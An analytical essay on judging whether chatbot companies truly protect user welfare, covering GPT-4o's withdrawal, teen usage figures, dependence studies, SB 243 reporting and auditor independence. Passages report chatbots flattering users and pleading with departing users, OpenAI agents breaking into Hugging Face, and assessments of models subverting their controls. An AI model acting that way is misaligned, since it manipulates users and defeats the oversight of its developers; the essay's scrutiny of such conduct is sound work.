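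Whether the ban lasts after the lawsuits end will be more informative. It was still in place at the time of The Media Brain's later *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*. That counts slightly in the company's favour, but new state laws on chatbots and minors have since made it riskier to bring back open-ended chat. Anand had told TIME that he expected to do so once the technology allowed safer conversations. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) said that an age limit leaves the incentives behind the design unchanged. Character.AI could answer this by removing manipulative farewells for adults too, and by publishing the resulting loss in time spent and revenue.

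### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The model's flattery had caused the trouble in 2025, and many of its remaining users were deeply attached to it, so removing it could look like a welfare protection that lost the company loyal customers.

OpenAI gave other reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help GPT-4o's users had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring older models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 0.1% at about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number several times larger.

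Even so, the cost was small for OpenAI. If 100,000 people paying $20 a month had all cancelled, the company would have lost $24 million a year, about 0.05% of its later annual revenue of $50 billion. It would also have saved the cost of maintaining an old model. Many of these users presumably stayed, because OpenAI offered a "Friendly" style and warmth controls in the newer models.

The company's earlier choice is more informative. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Altman restored it for paying customers, saying OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. So OpenAI kept the model while demand was strong and withdrew it when demand had almost gone, as a company that put engagement first would have done.

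The 0.1% figure also understates the appeal of GPT-4o, because the model was no longer the default and free users couldn't choose it. After the withdrawal, developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, and OpenAI let business and education customers keep it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

The withdrawal's effect on users is also uncertain. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that some isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that losing it could be like losing a close friend. A company that cared about these users might have given them more help with the change, or checked how they were doing three months later. Publishing the results of that follow-up would be better evidence of care than the withdrawal.

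### Facebook's 50 million hours

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company had reduced time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. He said he wanted people's time on the service to be well spent. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users, so the reduction came to around two minutes a day per person.

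Few companies have announced such a large fall in use as an achievement, and telling investors about it carried some risk. But in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that Facebook had been worried in 2017 because people were commenting and interacting less. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour exchanges between friends and family, a change partly meant to reverse that decline.

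Facebook may therefore have given up minutes of passive watching to protect a kind of engagement that it valued more. Its concern for users may still have been sincere, since a company can have more than one reason for a decision. But the 50 million hours are much weaker evidence of that concern, because a company worried only about its future would have had reason to make the same trade. A chatbot company could likewise shorten idle conversations while encouraging users to confide in the chatbot more often, and a judge who looked only at minutes would miss the second change.

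### Paying people to review dangerous conversations

Some protections cost money without reducing use. For example, a company can employ people to read conversations that its software has flagged for signs of suicide, psychosis or severe dependence, and decide what to do next. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that early in 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company has since started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

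Software can do the searching cheaply. Human review costs far more, because the number of reviewers has to grow with the number of users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share of 1.2 billion weekly users showed them today, that would be 840,000 people. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 140,000 hours a week, or 4,000 reviewers working 35 hours each. At an assumed $80,000 a year per reviewer, they would cost $320 million a year, about 0.6% of $50 billion in revenue.

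An engagement-first company might still pay for some review to reduce its legal risk. But review also produces records of what the company knew, which could be used against it in court if it did nothing. A company that only wanted to look caring might prefer an automatic hotline message and few records. Well-staffed review is therefore fairly good evidence of care, if the reviewers can act on what they find.

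A judge should ask how many human reviewers a company has per million users, how long a flagged conversation waits, and what share of flagged conversations a person reads. Ten clinicians at a company of OpenAI's size could review only a tiny fraction of them. Users also may not want strangers reading their most private conversations. A company could reasonably limit review to the most serious cases and tell users that it does so. It would then need fewer reviewers.

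### Time people value and time they regret

A company can reduce use of its chatbot without helping users. If ChatGPT answered more slowly, or refused to help with long documents, people might spend less time with it and be worse off. Usage caps on free accounts also reduce time spent, and they save the company money. Rewarding every drop in time spent would encourage companies to make their chatbots worse.

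Research on social media offers a way to separate time people value from time they regret. In a randomised experiment in 2020, reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period and gave some a tool to limit their own future screen time. The experiment included about 2,000 American adults, according to a summary from Brookings, a research institute.

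People who had received the payments continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that their use had been partly habit. People who could set limits for themselves also cut their use substantially, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already spending as much time as they wanted. The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to escape anxiety, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*.

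On that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend about 69 if they had no trouble with self-control. If a company imposes a limit that cuts 40 minutes evenly across all use, the person loses about 12 minutes they would rather not have spent and 28 they valued. A limit the person chooses is more likely to remove the unwanted minutes, because they know which use they regret.

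The 31% figure depends on the researchers' model and comes from social media during the first year of the pandemic, so it shouldn't be applied directly to chatbots. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to correct spreadsheets probably regrets very little of that time. The extra minutes in the farewell study are much easier to classify as unwanted, because most of the people whose conversations its researchers read had said a second time that they wanted to leave, and enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed.

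A company can find out which kind of time its protection removes by adding one step to the holdout test. After three months, it can ask people in both groups to choose whether to have the protection from then on, with neither option preselected. If most people who had it keep it, they probably didn't value the lost minutes. If most turn it off, the company may have made a real sacrifice for something its users didn't want.

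Their choice isn't perfect evidence, because Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. Some will turn off a protection that was helping them. The company could also ask both groups about their sleep and time with friends, and whether they were glad of the hours they had spent with the chatbot. If one protection ends pleas that kept people up at night and another slows down homework help, only the first is welfare design, even if each costs the company $3.36 million a year.

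## Reading published figures on use, retention and dependence

A company that runs holdout tests and follows up with its users knows much that outsiders don't. It can publish its findings or withhold them, and under the right conditions a judge can learn something from either choice.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 two economists showed why companies might voluntarily publish unflattering facts: Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

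Suppose five chatbot companies each know what share of their users is emotionally dependent, and the shares are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Nobody can fake the figure, publishing it is free, and parents know that every company has one. If all five kept quiet, parents would assume the average, 3%, for each. The companies at 1% and 2% would do better to publish. Parents would then assume 4% for the remaining three, so the company at 3% would publish too. Parents would then assume 4.5% for the last two, so the company at 4% would also publish. Parents could then work out the last company's figure even if it stayed silent.

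A company that puts engagement first has the same reason to publish good figures as one committed to its users' welfare. Good figures are therefore mainly evidence that users are doing well, and only indirectly evidence of the company's motives.

Fear of lawsuits can stop this process early. Suppose the legal trouble from publishing hurts a company as much as a 1.2-percentage-point increase in its dependence rate would. The companies at 1% and 2% still publish. Parents assume a rate of 4% for the silent companies, so the company at 3% would gain only one point by publishing, and it stays silent along with the two worst. A parent who assumed the worst about all three would judge the company at 3% unfairly. The legal risk is real for companies with young users. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children, according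 to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

Parents can also infer less from a company's silence when they don't know whether it has measured dependence. Suppose five more companies, with the same spread of rates, have never measured it. The companies at 4% and 5% can then stay silent and seem better than they are, because the seven silent companies average about 3.4%.

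That excuse is more plausible for some figures than for others. A chatbot company logs every message, so it can calculate daily minutes and retention whenever it likes. It may not know how many of its users are dependent, but a company can avoid finding bad news by not measuring dependence, so a judge should ask whether it has tried.

Companies also choose what to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week. That figure would include a teenager who asked one factual question and then spent ten hours confiding in the chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which covers a wider range of uses, 57% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots to find information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun and 12% for emotional support. If OpenAI reported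 the same categories from its own records, parents could compare the two sets of figures.

Finally, readers may not draw the right conclusion when a company doesn't publish a figure. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory game. Players with unfavourable information often withheld it, and many of the players they faced weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback, which parents rarely get about a chatbot.

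### OpenAI's first figures on teenagers

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised to "measure and publish what we are learning" but named no measures and set no date. Seven weeks later, on 7 October, it published early results in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post that also announced a college application planner and new study tools.

Reuters reported, in a story carried by Geo News, that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. It also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

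Common Sense Media published its "unacceptable risk" rating on the same day. OpenAI had already seen a draft of that assessment, so it may have timed its own figures as a reply. The figures could still be accurate, but OpenAI might not have published them if there had been no critical rating to answer, or if they had looked worse.

An average of 15 minutes is low compared with the 108 or so minutes a day that teenagers spent on TikTok in the experiment described earlier, or the 70 to 80 that Character.AI's users averaged. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI pubblica dati positivi su ChatGPT for Teens* reports that OpenAI instead used the roughly five hours a day that teenagers spend on social media, a more flattering comparison because it sets one chatbot against all social networks combined. ChatGPT's average is still low in the fairer comparison with TikTok alone, and a judge should give OpenAI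 credit for this.

### What an average can hide

We can learn little from the average about the teenagers parents worry about most. The table compares two imaginary groups of 1,000 teenagers with the same average. In one, everybody uses ChatGPT for 14.8 minutes a day. In the other, 985 use it for 9.5 minutes and 15 use it for six hours.

| Daily use | Everyone alike | A few very heavy users |
|---|---|---|
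| Average | 14.8 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| Median | 14.8 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 95th percentile | 14.8 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 99th percentile | 14.8 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Share of all time that the heaviest 15 account for | 1.5% | 37% |

Both groups are consistent with an average of under 15 minutes. The second is also consistent with the claim that fewer than 2% have sessions of over three hours, even if all 15 heavy users have one every day. If 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, as The Decoder estimated, 1.5% of them would be 1.5 million people.

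The percentiles the FTC asked for stop at the 95th, so even they would miss the heavy users in the second group. Anyone judging the figures also needs the 99th percentile, and preferably the 99.9th.

These groups are invented, but real use of AI apps is also very uneven. In a study of American children and teenagers described in Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), those who used generative AI apps spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on them. The median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, so the average was 13 times what the typical user spent.

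The average also depends on which days the company counts. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for 50 minutes on two days a week averages 50 minutes on the days of use but only 14 across the whole week. The period matters for figures on long sessions too. If 2% of teenagers spend over three hours on ChatGPT on an ordinary day, that is much more worrying than if 2% did so once in two months. News coverage of the figures doesn't make clear which days the average includes or what period the long-session figure covers.

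The figures may leave out any teenager whom OpenAI takes for an adult, which happened with the 13-year-olds played by the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers. Suppose OpenAI correctly identifies 88 of every 100 teenagers, who average 14 minutes a day, and misses the other 12, who average an hour. It would report an average of 14 minutes when the true average was 19.5. Teenagers who lie about their age to avoid restrictions may well be heavier users, though nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check.

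### Counting study time

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), OpenAI also reported that nearly 1.2 million teenagers used its learning visualisations in one week and more than 180,000 used Study Mode. Both figures are more informative as shares of all teenage users. Out of 100 million teenagers, 180,000 is fewer than one in 500. The true share is probably somewhat higher because OpenAI introduced the teenage version gradually, so some teenagers didn't yet have it.

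Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* reports that more than 80% of sessions longer than three hours included at least one prompt about learning. (InfoCom instead describes this as a share of the teenagers who had such sessions.) A long session can easily include one such prompt even if little of it is about learning. If 2% of messages concerned learning and were scattered at random, about 87% of 100-message sessions would contain at least one. The share of messages or minutes devoted to learning would be a much better measure.

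OpenAI's most useful comparison was between teenagers who already had the new version and those who didn't. Mint reports that those with access sent "on average 2.7 million more learning-related messages". No one person could send that many, so the figure must be a total, perhaps per day or per week. Spread over 50 million teenagers, it would be about one extra message for every 19 of them.

If OpenAI chose at random who got the new version first, this comparison was close to a holdout test. The company could then also report whether teenagers with the new version spent less time on ChatGPT, came back less often or slept better. Those results would be much better evidence about welfare design than the number of study messages, and OpenAI would already have most of the data.

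### Whether break reminders work

OpenAI's reminder figure isn't enough to show that the reminders work, because people end conversations all the time and the figure doesn't include how many would have stopped without a reminder.

Suppose that 48% of teenagers stop within five minutes of a reminder. If 45% of similar teenagers stop in the same five minutes without one, the reminder's effect is three percentage points. If only 10% would have stopped without it, the effect is 38 points. The published figure, "nearly half", fits both cases, so a judge who has only that figure can't tell which is right.

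A rate of 45% without reminders is plausible. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that the reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period. Many teenagers will be close to finishing by then. If the chance of stopping is constant from minute to minute, 45% will stop within five minutes when people stay for another 8.4 minutes on average, but only about 10% will when the average is 45 minutes.

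A holdout test would settle the question with little effort. With 10,000 teenagers in each group and one conversation from each, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, small enough to detect a three-point effect. OpenAI should also count minutes of use over the rest of the evening, since someone who takes a ten-minute break and then talks until midnight would still count as having taken a break.

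The reminder's trigger also needs checking. A rule based on 90 minutes of total use should have produced some reminders in the Institute's three-hour sessions, even though they were spread over several chats. If reminders often fail to appear, a figure based only on conversations where they did would leave out those failures.

### What researchers have measured about dependence

Minutes of use are a poor measure of emotional dependence. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies that tried to measure dependence more directly.

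*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, covering how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they felt when separated from it. A separate scale measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

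After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45, which is close to the bottom of the scale. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial more dependent and lonelier, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so the trial can't fully separate whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people talk to chatbots more. It also had no group without a chatbot.

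The trial shows why time spent can be a misleading measure of dependence. People with the expressive voice spent the most time with ChatGPT, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text, but they were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. A company that judged its designs only by how little time people spent would have preferred text. However, comparing people with equal use can distort the result, because the type of chatbot itself affected how long people used it. At high levels of use, the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared.

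Among heavy users, people assigned non-personal topics such as history and technology showed more emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics. A company that looks for dependence only in conversations about feelings could therefore miss some of it.

The other study, *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use of ChatGPT. It used software to search more than 4 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. eWeek's *Feeling Addicted to ChatGPT?* describes the same work as covering nearly 40 million interactions, and reports that most users don't engage with ChatGPT emotionally. The tenfold difference between the totals may arise because one conversation can include many exchanges, so anyone quoting such a figure should give the unit.

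OpenAI employees co-wrote both studies, and the company supplied the data. An outside team could hardly have analysed so many private conversations without OpenAI's help. The partnership is better evidence of good faith than a general research grant would be, because the researchers looked for harm and published some unwelcome results. However, OpenAI has no obligation to repeat the work on its current models.

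### How common dependence is

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users might be too attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for signs that someone was becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If the share of users were the same today, that would be 1.8 million of 1.2 billion weekly users.

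OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, so its estimates could change a lot as its methods improve. As a hypothetical example, if the software catches 80% of dependent users but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, a published figure of 0.15% means only about 0.06% of users are dependent. If it catches just 20% and wrongly flags one in 10,000, the true share is about 0.7%. The same published figure could fit true rates more than ten times apart. OpenAI would have to publish its actual error rates before anyone could narrow the range.

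A weekly rate also doesn't show how long dependence lasts. The same 1.8 million people might be counted every week, or the group might change from week to week, in which case many more would be affected over a year.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader kind of harm. The researchers used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that the chatbot might disempower people by leaving them with a distorted picture of reality, replacing their values with its own judgements, or leading them to act against their values.

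The study found severe potential for distorting someone's picture of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, their value judgements in about one in 2,100, and their actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common. These are estimates of potential because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did after the conversation. Some people may have recovered their own judgement later, and others may have been harmed in ways that left no trace in the chat.

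Two of the findings were awkward for Anthropic. The rate of potentially disempowering conversations appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others at the time, so training a chatbot only to please people could make the problem worse. A company that put engagement first would have had reason to leave both findings out, so publishing them is moderately good evidence in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic may also have gained from looking candid, since its reputation rests partly on safety.

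Nobody can rank OpenAI and Anthropic from these figures, because OpenAI counted users and messages, while Anthropic counted conversations and looked for something different. The choice of unit alone can change a rate greatly. If one conversation in 1,300 (about 0.08%) has a problem, problems occur at random, and each person has 20 conversations a week, then about 1.5% of people would have at least one such conversation a week. A company that wanted to look good would publish the rate per conversation, or the rate per message, which would be even lower.

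### Figures that would be hard to fake

The most valuable addition would be a promise to publish specific figures on a schedule. If a company announces in January exactly which figures it will publish every July, it can't drop a bad one without everyone noticing. Parents will know that the figure exists, so they can again treat its absence as bad news.

Suppose that any company would lose 20 units by publishing disappointing figures, and that promising to publish before seeing the results would earn it trust worth 8. A committed company thinks it has a 20% chance of disappointing figures, so it expects to lose 4 and gain 8. An engagement-first company thinks it has a 70% chance, so it expects to lose 14 and gain 8. Only the committed company makes the promise. If both had waited to see their results, each would have published only if its figures were good, and a judge would have learned much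 less about either company.

The table compares a set of figures proposed here with the annual reports that California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires from July 2027.

| What the company publishes | Trick it prevents | Required by SB 243? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily minutes at the median and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, across all its products | Hiding heavy users behind an average | No |
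| Retention, with a separate figure for people who want to cut down | Presenting unwanted habits as satisfaction | No |
| Signs of dependence per user and per conversation, with the detector's error rates | Choosing the unit that looks best | No |
| Holdout results for every major protection, including those that failed | Counting people who would have stopped anyway | No |
| Crisis referrals, and how many conversations called for one | Presenting a large number of referrals as good care | Number of referrals only |
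| Procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts | Claiming to have a procedure without describing it | Yes |

To measure retention among people who want to cut down, a company could ask a random sample of users whether they would like to use the chatbot less, then see how many still use it daily a month later. If 70% of those who want to cut down still do, against 50% of equally heavy users who are happy with their habits, the product may be keeping people using it against their wishes. The company would need to match the two groups by earlier use, because people who want to cut down probably use the chatbot more to begin with. This measure would help distinguish the pharmacist's habit from the widower's, which ordinary retention figures can't do.

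Fixed definitions matter as much as the choice of figures. A company could reduce its share of three-hour sessions without anyone using the product less, by counting a new session after every five-minute pause. It could also lower average use by attracting many light users. If 500 teenagers who spend one minute a day joined the 1,000 in the earlier example, the average would fall from 14.8 minutes to 10.2, even though the 15 heaviest users spent as much time as before. A company with a good reason to change a definition should publish the old and new versions side by side for at least a year.

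Someone outside the company would need to verify even a perfect set of figures, though a former employee or a court document might also expose false ones.

### What California will require

SB 243 requires much less than this. Each year, companies that run companion chatbots will have to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports on its website.

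The number of referrals is hard to interpret alone. Two companies could each report 50,000 even if one had served 60,000 people in crisis and the other 500,000. A rise from one year to the next could mean that the chatbot has become more careful, that it has more users or that more of them are in distress. A company could also raise the number by showing a hotline whenever anyone mentions sadness, which would probably teach people to ignore it. The number would be much more useful if companies also had to report how many conversations called for a referral, as estimated by clinicians reviewing a random sample.

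The law will still help because it requires companies to count the same event every year, stops them from withholding embarrassing numbers, and covers companies that would never have volunteered anything. But merely complying with a legal requirement is almost no evidence of motive. A company that also published its 99th-percentile use or a failed holdout test would give stronger evidence, and it could do so before July 2027.

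Some makers of general-purpose chatbots may argue that they don't run companion chatbots and so needn't report. If a company files a report without testing that argument in court, an evaluator could reasonably count that in its favour.

### Privacy, and the cost of going first

Companies sometimes have good privacy reasons to withhold information. A record that someone uses a chatbot at three in the morning, or that software has flagged them as dependent, is highly sensitive. Published totals carry far less risk. Among 100 million teenage users, the 0.1% who use ChatGPT most are 100,000 people, so publishing how long that group spends on it would identify nobody. A company can leave out any group smaller than, say, 1,000 people, which mainly affects breakdowns by small town or rare condition.

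Measuring dependence is more intrusive than publishing the figures, because software has to examine intimate conversations. Users may object even if no employee reads them. The company could limit the analysis to a random sample, delete the labels once it has the totals and let people opt out. Opt-outs would make the figures less accurate, since people with the most to hide may be the most likely to opt out, but the company could report how many did.

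The penalty on companies that publish first is harder to fix. Suppose one company reports that 0.2% of its users seem dependent, while a rival with a true rate of 0.6% reports nothing. Journalists can turn the first company's figure into a headline about hundreds of thousands of people. They have no figure for the rival, so the more careful company looks worse. OpenAI took a similar risk in October 2025, when it published percentages that anyone could multiply by its number of users to get more than a million people a week.

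If critics punish the first company to publish, the others will learn to stay silent. A parent or journalist can avoid this by judging the decision to publish separately from the figure, and by asking every rival for the same figure before comparing them. Until a rival answers, it is reasonable to assume its rate is at least as bad as the published one, unless the company is too small or too new to have measured it.

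Companies could also agree to publish the same figures on the same day, through a trade body or a university. The press would then cover each company alongside its competitors, and one that pulled out shortly before the date would have to explain why. An engagement-first company might join just to avoid that embarrassment. Joining would then be weaker evidence of its motives, but parents would still get a figure they could compare.

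## Judging an independent audit and the access behind it

Even if every chatbot company published the same figures, parents would still need an outsider to check them. When companies say "independent audit", they can mean anything from a week of typing into the public app to months of work inside the company's offices. How much an auditor can find out depends largely on data access, meaning permission to examine usage records, experiments or internal documents as well as the public product.

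### What each level of access can answer

The table lists six levels of access, roughly in order of how reluctant a company is likely to be to grant them.

| Access | A welfare question the auditor can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Does the chatbot plead with people who say goodbye? | How often real users meet this |
| Test accounts whose settings the company confirms | Does a protection work when it is on? | How many users have it on |
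| Aggregate logs (totals from usage records) | How many people talk to it for hours a day, month after month? | Whether the chatbot caused the habit |
| Experiment results | Did a protection cut use or improve sleep? | Why the company kept or dropped it |
| Training targets and internal documents | Did the company reward the model for bringing people back? | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
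| Interviews with staff | Which warnings did managers overrule? | How many users came to harm |

Auditors with deeper access still need the shallower kinds. Even with perfect logs, they may never learn that managers dismissed a warning about flattery. An employee may remember the warning but have no idea how many people the flattery harmed.

A company can confirm the settings used in an audit with very little effort, and doing so can prevent long arguments. Common Sense Media audited ChatGPT for Teens without company data, and OpenAI could have resolved much of the dispute over missing alerts by confirming when alerts became active on each account.

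Auditors who have only test accounts can't study emotional dependence that develops over months, because testers can't become dependent on schedule. They need either logs that follow the same users over time or a panel of users who agree to share their conversations and answer questions every month. The company can't easily block a panel, and a panel also lets researchers ask about sleep and friendships, which logs don't record.

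But a panel has to be large. If 1% of users become dependent within six months, a panel of 2,000 will include about 20 of them, and the 95% confidence interval will run from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and the people in most trouble may drop out. With access to logs, an auditor could follow a million people at little extra cost and use the panel to interpret patterns in the logs.

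### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor with excellent access may still write a flattering report if the company can replace them. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid themselves. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

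Plants could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), according to interviews in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Taking the pollution readings cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half, or 233 according to 3ie, a body that helped fund the research, for a new system with four parts:

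- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

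Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

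This makes a large difference to anyone relying on a pass. Suppose 50 of 100 readings are truly over the limit and every clean reading passes. With 29 false passes, 37% of the 79 passes would be wrong, compared with 11% of 56 passes if only 6 were false.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so honest audits put the dirtiest plants at the most risk.

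Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What carries over to chatbots

An auditor who hopes for more work from a chatbot company has the same reason to be lenient as one who hoped to be rehired by a dye factory. Random assignment, a common fund and surprise re-checks could all reduce this conflict of interest, and a trade body could set them up without waiting for a law.

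Repeating a measurement is harder with a chatbot than with a chimney because companies change their models, so a second auditor who arrives two weeks later may be testing a different product. The company would have to keep the old version and a copy of the logs, preferably with someone it doesn't control. The second auditor could then recalculate some of the published figures. If the first auditor falsified 3 of 25 figures, a second auditor who re-checks 5 at random has about a 50% chance of catching at least one. That is probably enough to deter an auditor who would lose all future work if caught.

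Gujarat also had an agreed limit for each pollutant. Researchers still measure emotional dependence in different ways, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same users. Until researchers agree on a scale, auditors could start with facts that need less interpretation, such as how long the heaviest users spend on the product or whether a break reminder changed anything in a holdout test.

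Finally, random assignment of auditors works well with hundreds of plants, but there are so few chatbot companies and qualified auditors that a leading company would soon have worked with every auditor. Those auditors may also depend on the company for something besides money. A research group that needs access to unreleased models has reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it never accepts a fee.

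### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations that would work with its internal models and systems.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. METR, which measures what AI models can do and how they might go wrong, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a non-profit lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training.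 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the announced assessments covers user welfare. Transluce's comes closest, because the tests it will review include some for manipulation. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check on the quality of those tests, not a study of how people fare after months of using ChatGPT.

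Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for models that undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control, where alignment means roughly that a model does what it should. OpenAI's announcement also refers to models that work against their developers' intentions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) instead describes a study of whether models could secretly act against users, which makes the work easy to mistake for a welfare audit. But a chatbot that kept lonely people talking because its developers had rewarded it for doing so would be carrying out their intentions, and could pass.

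The company's earlier outside tests have the same gap. OpenAI's examples for GPT-5 are long independent tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. These are serious dangers, but a parent who hears that "outside experts tested the model" learns nothing about whether it encourages dependence.

### The terms of access

Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce gets access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many records from earlier training and testing. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

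If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may see it before release and ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee gets the full version of the report.

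The most valuable term is that Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That term would hurt a company with something to hide, because every refusal becomes public. OpenAI could still refuse requests about its most embarrassing records, but readers would know where the gaps were.

Apollo's terms on interviews are tighter. OpenAI approves a list of employees, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Under the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good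 Evaluators*, OpenAI also can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

These rules protect OpenAI from publishing an employee's mistaken rumour as fact. They also make it risky for an employee to raise a concern, because OpenAI may soon learn who raised it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, but objected that nobody would see OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

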